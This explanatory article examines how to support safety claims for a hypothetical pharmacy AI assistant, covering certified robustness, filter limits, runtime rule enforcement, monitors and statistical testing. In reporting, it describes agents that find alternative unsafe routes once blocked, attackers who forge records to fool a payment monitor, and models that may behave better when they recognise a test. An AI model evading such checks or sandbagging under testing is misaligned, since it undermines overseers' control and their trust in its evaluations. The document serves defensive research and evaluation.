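Most points in such a region do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues found that small regions contain few sentences that the researchers had not already seen. Larger regions contain more, but proofs about them fail more often. Drawing each region around a sentence and its automatically generated variants, rather than extending it a fixed distance in every direction, included more new sentences and made proofs succeed more often.

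A verified region can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. When the researchers had a language model rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This rephrasing does not ask about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network labels it wrongly.

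The other task was to recognise medical questions. The automatic edits for it left out negation, because adding "no" to "pain when straightening knee" makes the right label uncertain. A pharmacy would have to make similar decisions about numbers, units and drug names, and its certificate would depend on those decisions. The proof also covers only the small network, so it cannot reveal errors in the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

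### How guarantees shrink over a conversation

A guarantee for one message becomes weaker over a conversation, because an attacker can send many messages and adapt each one to the last reply. Let p be the lowest probability that the system stays safe through one turn, from any safe starting point and for any message that the certificate covers. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least p^k. This bound holds even if the turns are not independent, because p is the worst case over all safe starting points, whatever earlier messages led to them.

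With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. An operator who needed at least 0.9 would have to end every conversation after two turns. These numbers are lower limits, and a real system may do much better. But *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound p^k is exact for some systems, so proving a higher one requires some further fact about the system.

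The Multi-Turn Certified Robustness framework uses the fact that conversations tend to stay on similar topics for several turns. It represents the conversation so far as a point in an embedding space and sorts these points into groups. For each group, it estimates the worst-case probability that the next turn is safe and stays in the group. It also estimates the probability that the conversation stays safe when it moves between groups. Multiplying these probabilities over a conversation gives the guarantee.

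In their example, a conversation has 20 turns and changes group three times. A turn that stays in the same group is safe with probability 0.98, and a turn that changes group is safe with probability 0.7. The probability that the whole conversation is safe is then 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. Using p = 0.9 for all 20 turns gives 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

The improvement depends heavily on the number of changes. In another of their calculations, with p = 0.95 and one change, grouping raises the guarantee over 50 turns from 0.08 to 0.26. With five changes, grouping gives a lower guarantee than plain multiplication. The attacker chooses the messages and so influences how often the conversation changes group. If an attacker could force a change at every turn, the guarantee in the first example would fall to 0.7^20, which is less than 0.001. An operator who relies on the limit of three changes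 therefore has to enforce it.

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024. They built the groups from 500 harmless conversations and took 150 harmful requests from a public collection. The table shows their results for ten turns. In the last column, the requests escalated gradually, and a conversation counted as safe only if every turn was safe.

| Model | Plain multiplication | Reported certificate | Conversations that stayed safe |
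|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues note that observed safety was above the certified level in every case. This is weak support for the certificate, because it covers the worst possible attacker and they tried only two kinds of attack, with fixed templates for the escalating one. A stronger attacker could push safety below the certified level without contradicting these results.

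The formal guarantee also covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, so it does not cover an attacker who writes freely, as in the escalating conversations. The researchers estimated the formula's inputs by testing a random sample of 100 altered prompts per group and using the share of safe responses as the group's safety. That share estimates the group's average safety, but the theorem requires the worst case.

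### Testing the "safety persistence" bound

Liu and colleagues present the second part of their framework, safety persistence, as a way to slow the decline. They give each safe conversation a margin, its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every allowed attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of the margin. They prove that the probability of staying safe over k turns is then at least β^k, and describe this as an improvement on p^k whenever β is greater than p.

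By their own definitions, β can never be greater than p. Both cover the same safe states and the same attackers, but they refer to different events:

- p is the lowest probability that the next state is safe.
- β is at most the lowest probability that the next state is safe and has kept enough margin.

A state is never more likely to be safe with its margin kept than to be safe at all. This also holds in the worst case, so β ≤ p. The bound β^k is valid, but it is never better than plain multiplication.

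In one example, they set β = 0.98 and p = 0.9 and calculate how many turns a conversation can last if it must stay safe with probability 0.9. They get five turns with persistence and one without. No system can have these values, because p must be at least 0.98 when β is 0.98, and plain multiplication then also allows five turns.

Their experiment reports β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2, which seems to contradict this. But they estimated β as an average over 100 sampled cases per group, whereas the definition requires a worst case. The estimate also has a standard error of about 0.04, four times the difference between β and p.

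The error also affects the table, whose certificates come from a formula that combines grouping with persistence. This formula equals the grouping bound multiplied by β once for every change of group, so it cannot exceed the grouping bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for grouping alone, which cannot both be right for the same inputs. A safety claim should therefore not rely on the persistence part, which leaves grouping, with its limit on changes, and plain multiplication.

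### What no fast filter can do

Several of these certificates depend on a filter that recognises harmful messages. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can do this reliably. Their main theorem has five conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.
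- The filter runs much faster than the language model.
- The filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it checks a prompt.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- The model is one that the researchers construct for the proof.

Under these conditions, the filter cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it has to accept both or reject both. This is consistent with erase-and-check, whose guarantee applies only to requests that the filter already flags.

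Further theorems cover slower filters, including some that use more computation than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another theorem is about filters that read the model's output. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's.

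Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that no method of building such filters works for every model. They do not show that a method would fail for the pharmacy's model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their own model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason for caution when a buyer puts a filter around a model from a vendor it does not trust.

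A filter might still succeed outside these conditions if it can inspect the model's internal workings or is as powerful as the model, although someone would then have to show that the filter itself is safe. An operator could also drop the requirement to accept varied prompts, for example by letting customers choose from a fixed list of questions.

Ball and colleagues also accept that filtering outputs is simple when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is easy to recognise in a refill order without a valid prescription, but not in dangerous dosing advice.

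## Proving what the surrounding software will allow

The language model can only request a refill, and the ordinary software that processes the request can reject it. Runtime enforcement checks each proposed action against rules and blocks violations before they take effect. If every refill order must pass such a check, claim A can hold without any proof about the model.

### Claim A as a formula

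In words, the rule is that the system must verify a patient's identity, and find a valid prescription for the same patient and medicine, before it orders a refill. Temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic, makes this exact:

□ ∀p ∀m [ order(p, m) → ◆ verified(p) ∧ ◆ valid(p, m) ]

The square means "at every step" and the diamond means "at some earlier step". So at every step, for every patient p and medicine m, if the assistant orders m for p, then p's identity was verified at some earlier step and a valid prescription of m for p was found at some earlier step.

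A checker applies the formula to the trace, which is the list of tool calls so far and their results. Here are two traces from conversations with the same customer, patient 17:

| Step | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity of patient 17: verified | Verify identity of patient 17: verified |
| 2 | Check lisinopril prescription of patient 17: valid | Check lisinopril prescription of patient 17: valid |
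| 3 | Order lisinopril for patient 17: order goes out | Order oxycodone for patient 52: checker blocks the order |

In the blocked trace, the customer has also asked for her husband's oxycodone. A looser rule that required only an identity check and a prescription check before any order would allow this one, because both checks have already happened. The formula blocks it because neither check was about patient 52.

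The proof that no violation gets past the checker is short. The trace is empty when a conversation starts, so it satisfies the rule. The checker lets a call through only if the trace with that call added still satisfies the rule. The trace therefore satisfies the rule after any number of calls. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, because the model can only propose calls.

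Blocking can enforce only rules about what must not happen. The pharmacy might also want the assistant to tell the patient whenever an order fails. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) treat such a duty as open until the session ends, because the assistant could still fulfil it later. The checker can therefore report a violation only when the session ends, and by then there is no action left to block.

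### Two systems that enforce such rules

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a checker called Agent-C. Developers write rules for it in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after". One of the paper's rules, for an online shop, is close to claim A. Before the assistant opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer's account by e-mail address, and the order must belong to that account.

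Agent-C works as follows:

1. It translates the rules into first-order logic, the kind of logic used in the formula above.
2. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace. It also reads any facts that the rules need from the shop's database, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, checks whether the longer trace can still satisfy the rules.
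4. If it can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They also wrote 17 hostile tasks for a shop and 17 for an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the shop's policy only in its instructions, broke the policy in 7% of ordinary shop tasks and in 13 of the 17 hostile ones. In five of those it did what the attacker wanted. With Agent-C, it never broke the policy, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed within the rules rose from 77% to 80%. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 11% to 42%, probably because a blocked call gives the model another chance to get the step right.

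They also tried DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call, but it still allowed the assistant to show order details before identifying the customer. Such a judge is easier to set up because it reads the policy in English, but it can make mistakes, so it can't guarantee that the assistant will follow the policy.

A blocked assistant may have no good way to continue. To deal with this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model first write a plan as a flowchart of tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to take. Before any tool runs, a program verifier checks that every call will receive valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

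In one example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The model's plan looks up the reservation and the time of booking but never checks whether any of the flights have been flown. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the fault, and the model writes a new plan. In the experiments, the model could retry up to eight times.

The model may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each call when the model makes it. If Soteria blocks a call, the model receives the remaining steps of the plan and can choose another call.

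He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, and no run broke a rule. The other methods they tried reached at most 93% compliance on any set of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56% for the best alternative. However, the cost per task rose to $0.80, from about $0.32 without any safeguard.

The guarantee comes from the check on each call. With the verified plans but without that check, Gemini 3 Flash followed the rules in only 58% of airline tasks. The plans seem to help mainly with finishing the task.

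A score of 100% also cannot show that the formal rules match the airline's policy. He and colleagues count a run as compliant if its trace satisfies those rules, and Soteria blocks every call that would break them, so a lower score would have revealed a bug in Soteria. The researchers corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Enforcement does not always leave a useful assistant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. In one, which used τ-bench, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they got through less than one task in 20 with a correct result and no unsafe step. The review rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low, since each rests on only one or two studies. Even so, if the pharmacy's assistant can also edit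 patient records or send instructions to the staff who fill orders, a check on the ordering tool leaves those routes open.

### What the trace has to record

A checker can use only the information it receives. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings of agents through an existing monitoring program. They wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes something or sends money. The rules flagged 70% of the 1,931 successful attacks in one collection, AgentDojo, and 72% of the 483 attacks in another, STAC. They also flagged 29% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, far too many for automatic blocking.

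Much of this imprecision comes from missing information. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore flags every risky action, legitimate or not. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. None of the attack collections included timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

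This limit is specific to the recordings. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps replying, just over half of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

More specific rules did better. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the earlier account data. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the general rule about payments, but detection fell from 79% to 70%.

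But an attacker can forge the data that such a rule relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then required the payee to come from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. After that, none of the forgeries they tried worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who could tamper with the lookup would still succeed.

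The pharmacy is in a better position than these collections because its identity and prescription checks are tool calls, whose results its software can record directly. Each record should include the patient, the medicine, the time and the system that supplied the result.

### Bad orders that obey the rule

The formula for claim A can allow an order that no valid prescription covers. Suppose a prescription has one refill left, and the assistant checks it, orders the refill, and then orders it again. The formula allows the second order because the diamond requires only a valid result at some earlier step. A time limit would not help if the second order came a minute later.

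The rule should instead use the number of refills left when the order is placed. Agent-C can read such facts from a database, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database in the meantime. In a pharmacy, a doctor could cancel a prescription between the check and the order. The ordering software should therefore check the prescription and place the order in a single database operation that nothing can interrupt.

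Translating a policy into logic can also change its meaning. Suppose customers may order medicine for themselves or for a child in their care, but the formal rule accepts any patient who is verified or is a child in somebody's care. A stranger could then order medicine for any child. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy text, and these worked as well as the handwritten ones on ordinary shop tasks, but ordinary customers would rarely expose a mistake like the one about children. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

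People get specifications wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems with formal specifications. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's developers had accepted all of them.

A rule also fails if the model supplies the facts that the rule is supposed to check. If an order form has a field called "identity verified" and the model fills it in, the checker enforces only that the model writes "yes". Agent-C's experiments include a milder case, a tool added to record the customer confirmation that some policies require. The model decides when to call this tool and could record a confirmation that the customer never gave.

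The shop's identity check has a similar weakness. It accepts an e-mail address, so anyone who knows a customer's address can pass the check. The rule also does not require the customer to supply the address, so the model could take it from somewhere else.

Xiao and colleagues write each rule in two parts, which makes such dependencies visible. One part states what the surroundings must supply, such as valid authorization data. The other states what the agent must do if they supply it. The pharmacy could likewise take the patient's identity from its login system, which the model cannot change, and the number of refills from its prescription records. The rule then becomes:

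□ ∀p ∀m [ order(p, m) → p = logged-in patient ∧ refills left(p, m) > 0 ]

This version needs no diamond, because the ordering software looks up both facts when it receives the order. It is stricter than the policy about children, so the pharmacy would have to add a condition for parents. The proof of claim A now depends on four assumptions, none of them about the model:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
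|---|---|
| Every refill order passes through the check | A second tool that can place orders, or staff who act on the assistant's messages |
| The login system identifies the right person | A stolen phone or a shared password |
| The prescription records are correct | A forged prescription or a data-entry mistake |
| The checking software implements the rule | A programming error |

### Cheaper proofs about ordinary code

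The pharmacy can rule out programming errors by proving the checking software correct, which has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

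A language model can write these proofs without having to be trusted, because a separate program, the proof checker, examines each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if the model produces nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 MB and assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

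According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted existing fuzz tests into the specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude then proved that no input within the size limit causes a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

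Automatic conversion was possible because developers had already written the tests, and because "does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program. The pharmacy's rule about prescriptions is specific to its business, so somebody still has to write it and check it against the law and the pharmacy's policy. A proof could then cover the code that reads an order, looks up the patient and releases the refill, for every order the code might receive.

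Rules that depend on the trace also need a reliable monitor. Kamath and colleagues proved Agent-C's algorithm correct on paper, but a program that implements it can still contain mistakes. One monitor, VeriMon, already has a machine-checked algorithm. Kekatos and colleagues ran it on the STAC attacks, and it flagged the same 347 attacks as three other monitors.

### Checking replies against written rules

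Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that applies exact logic to an assistant's words. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) explains how these Automated Reasoning checks work:

1. The customer uploads a policy document. The service extracts rules from it and writes them in formal logic, and the customer can review and test them.
2. When the assistant replies to a user, the service translates the question and the reply into the same logic.
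3. A solver compares the translation with the rules. It returns "valid" if the reply is correct, "invalid" if it is incorrect, and "satisfiable" if that depends on facts that nobody has stated.

*VERAFI* (2025) describes the service as an implementation of a method in which a language model does the translating.

Suppose the assistant replies that the dose in the earlier example, two acetaminophen tablets every four hours, is within the daily limit of 4,000 mg. If the tablets are 500 mg, the solver returns "invalid". If the customer has not mentioned the strength, it returns "satisfiable", and the assistant can ask for it. This is an advantage over a filter that has to label every reply safe or dangerous.

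The solver's logic is exact, but the translation can be wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends two 500 mg tablets "every four to six hours" and the translation records only the six-hour interval. The solver computes 4,000 mg a day and returns "valid", although a patient who takes the tablets every four hours will take 6,000 mg. AWS lets customers set a confidence threshold for the translation, but this helps only if wrong translations tend to receive lower confidence scores.

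The figure of "up to 99% verification accuracy" comes from AWS itself, which did not say in its announcement which documents or replies it tested, and "up to" makes the figure a maximum. Accuracy is also a poor measure when failures are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a checker that approves every reply is 99.9% accurate. The pharmacy would need an independent test that uses questions like those its customers ask and measures how many dangerous replies the service approves.

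Even a perfect translation would not be enough for claim B, because the danger often depends on facts and medical judgments that no policy document contains.

Rules about actions do little to fill this gap. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information. The rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. An agent can give bad advice without calling a tool, as in the Air Canada case, so the trace may contain nothing for the rules to check.

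## Bounding the failure rate with test conversations

Nobody can prove that the pharmacy's assistant avoids dangerous dosing advice, so the evidence for claim B has to come from tests. Testers run the assistant on many conversations, graders look for failures, and the testers then calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

### Counting clean conversations

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, and testers draw n conversations independently. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

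(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 0.3%. Claim B requires a bound of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean conversations. The pharmacy handles that many in nine days, but a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours to read them, or about five years of full-time work.

If a failure occurs during the test, it takes more conversations to establish the same bound. With one failure in n conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/n, the rate at which the probability of seeing at most one failure is 5%.

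| Failures found | Conversations needed for claim B | Chance that an assistant with half the tolerated rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% |

The last column shows the drawback of a short test. An assistant that fails in 1 in 200,000 conversations comfortably satisfies claim B, but it averages 1.5 failures in 300,000 conversations, so it usually fails a test that allows none.

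Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan 300,000 conversations, find one failure, and continue to 474,000 in the hope of finding no more. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Exact intervals and short dialogues

The table uses the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934. For k failures in n conversations, the upper bound is the rate p that solves:

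probability of k or fewer failures in n conversations at rate p = 0.05

*COIN* (2025) describes the bound as the largest failure rate at which the observed result is still plausible. The method uses exact probabilities, which matters when failures are rare, because the "plus or minus" formula used for opinion polls would turn zero failures into a rate of 0% with no margin of error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of a two-sided interval is zero after a test with no failures.

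Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, apply such intervals to language models. Lumos is a programming language in which a developer describes a population of test inputs and draws from it at random. One of its programs, which encodes a method from an earlier study, tests dialogues of three turns:

1. The developer collects questions that may elicit harmful answers and links those with similar meanings.
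2. The program picks a first question at random, then a question linked to the first, then one linked to the second, without repeats.
3. It puts the questions to the model in order, each time including the conversation so far.
4. A grader checks the replies, and the conversation counts as safe only if all three are safe.
5. The program repeats this n times from a fresh start and calculates the interval from the number of safe conversations.

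Each conversation counts as a single draw, so its turns can influence one another without affecting the calculation. The calculation also holds in a variant where the program chooses the next question based on whether the model refused the last one, because nothing carries over from one conversation to another.

For dialogue results, Chaudhary and colleagues refer to the earlier study. Their own experiments cover driving images and e-mail privacy. In one experiment, they asked Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear. With 200 samples per condition, the interval for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. A sample of 200 is plenty to detect a difference that large, but it would be almost useless for claim B, because 200 conversations without a failure only bound the failure rate at 1.5%,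 about 1,500 times the tolerated rate.

The privacy experiment shows how much the sampling settings matter. Sampling one reply per prompt gave an interval of 94% to 99% for the rate at which an e-mail address stayed private. A verifier that accounts for every reply a model could give produced average bounds of 52% and 76% for the small model Qwen3-4B. The sampled replies reflect only the model's default way of choosing tokens, so a pharmacy that tests its model at one temperature has not bounded the failure rate at another.

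### When 300,000 conversations count as fewer

The bound holds if the test conversations are drawn independently, come from the population in the claim, and all test the same system. Chaudhary and colleagues extend the last condition to the grader and any other tools, which must not carry anything over from one conversation to the next or change during the test. If the pharmacy rewrites the assistant's instructions halfway through, it has two tests of 150,000 conversations each, and only the second covers the current version.

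Kaur notes that a test that finds no failures in one population puts no upper bound on the failure rate in another. Someone therefore has to show separately that the test resembles real use.

Independence often fails because testers stretch a small set of questions. Suppose they take 12,000 customer questions and have a language model rephrase each one until there are 25 versions. They now have 300,000 conversations, but an assistant that answers one version safely will probably answer the other 24 safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

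effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per question and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 300,000 conversations count as about 88,000 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would count as 12,000, and a test with no failures would support a bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 4,000.

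Kaur considers this formula a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of versions its own failure rate. The two methods can differ considerably for rare failures. With the same m and ρ, claim B requires about a million clean conversations under the design effect formula and about 607,000 under the beta-binomial model. A random sample of real conversations avoids the problem.

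Repeated replies to one prompt have the same effect. Kaur's example is the safety report for Claude 2, a 2023 model, for which Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts had a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful replies would be closer to what users experience, but the report does not state how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

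### The evidential ceiling

An upper bound does not determine how far a sceptical regulator should change their mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, for example that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For a clean test:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

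Multiplying the regulator's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful requests. If the two candidate failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio for a run with no failures is 0.77. A regulator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%, so passing the test is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

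Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the furthest that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. In the direction of safety, a clean test reaches it, and rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it. The table shows how many clean conversations are needed for different goals, according to Kaur's calculations:

| Goal | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
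|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 95% upper bound at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right goal for testing depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers approving an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, Kaur's rule is that testing should divide those odds by 100. For claim B, this takes about three times as many conversations as the 95% bound.

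Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 independent trials. No clean test of that size can halve the odds if the rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and claim B's limit is just below this boundary. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem, but the boundary depends entirely on the test budget. The pharmacy could test more than 100,000 conversations if most of the grading were automatic. For a harm a thousand times rarer, no realistic budget would be enough.

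A stricter scoring rule can also make failures common enough to measure with test conversations. For example, graders could count every dose above the maximum on the label, not only those that could put a patient in hospital. The result then applies to the broader category of failures.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

One failure in n conversations has a likelihood ratio about twice that of a clean test, because the higher rate makes a failure twice as likely. In the AdvBench example the ratio is 1.54, so the failure shifts the odds towards the higher rate by more than a clean test would shift them the other way. Kaur calculates the rate at which the two results carry equal weight:

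crossing rate ≈ 0.69/n

With 520 prompts, a clean test is stronger evidence than one failure when the failure rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker when it is below. At a rate of 1 in 100, Kaur finds that the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

That comparison is easy to misread because both results favour the lower rate at 1 in 100. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower rate, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either. Similarly, an assistant at claim B's limit would produce three failures in 300,000 conversations on average, so finding one favours the lower rate by a factor of about 2.2, even though one failure is too many to establish the 95% bound.

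If testers can reproduce a failure, they also know that the assistant is capable of giving the advice in question, but they cannot rule out that capability with any number of conversations without failures.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of getting a clean result on each. At 1 in 1,000, it would still get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. At claim B's limit of 1 in 100,000, it would get a clean result on even the largest suite 98% of the time.

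Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

These figures depend only on the number of items and on harm rates that Kaur assumed, so they do not show which suites are better. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests. Kaur advises developers to publish the bound, which would take no extra work, instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs. In nine safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

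### Searches that can tell safe from unsafe

Testers can also search deliberately for failures, which is called red teaming. Kaur's formula covers this too, with two different rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a search campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. A campaign that finds nothing has the likelihood ratio:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

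If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀), one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 90% of acceptable systems, finding nothing is no evidence of safety. With q₀ at 85%, even five unsuccessful campaigns lower the odds by less than one does with q₀ at 10%. Developers usually report only how often an attack succeeds, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

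Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. The pharmacy could estimate q₁ by giving its testers a copy of the assistant with a planted flaw, such as an outdated table of maximum doses, and recording how often they find it. To estimate q₀, it would need a copy it already knows is acceptable. If the real assistant recognises tests and behaves better during them, the estimate of q₁ from the planted flaw will be too high.

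Each campaign counts as one trial. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting the messages as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that graders recognise every failure. If a grader catches only 80% of them, a clean test bounds 0.8 × p instead of p, and claim B needs 300,000 / 0.8 = 375,000 conversations.

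The 80% is an estimate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a Clopper-Pearson bound for the share of attacks that an automatic grader misses, and the pharmacy could do the same. If its grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%, which raises the required sample to about 415,000. Each of the two bounds can be wrong in 5% of repetitions, so the combined result has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.

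Graders also flag safe conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from epidemiology. With the failure rate as the quantity of interest, it reads:

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here, s is the share of failures the grader catches, and f is the share of safe conversations it flags. Researchers estimate both from conversations that people have also labelled.

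For example, in *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 500 scripted conversations with each of eight models. In each conversation, a user with a serious condition says they plan to treat it themselves and asks about medication over three turns. GPT-4o graded all 4,000 conversations, and two physicians labelled 400 of them. The physicians found unsafe guidance in 282 of the 400, and the grader found it in 264. The published agreement scores imply that the grader missed 22 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged four safe ones, so s is about 92% and f about 3.4%. The grader flagged 71.6% of all 4,000 conversations, and correcting this with the formula gives about 77%.

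The correction works well here because unsafe guidance was common. At claim B's rate, it would require knowing f to within a few parts in a million. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled items narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which is 10,000 times claim B's limit.

The pharmacy would do better to have pharmacists read every flagged conversation. With f at 3.4%, they would read about 10,000 of 300,000 conversations, which would take 340 hours. Safe conversations that the grader flags would then add to the reading time but not distort the result.

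The grader still misses some failures, and it is hard to measure how many because failures are rare. If the assistant fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the pharmacy would have to read about 10 million random conversations to collect 100 failures to test the grader on. In practice, it would have to write dangerous replies itself or take them from a weaker model, and the grader may catch those at a different rate from the assistant's own failures.

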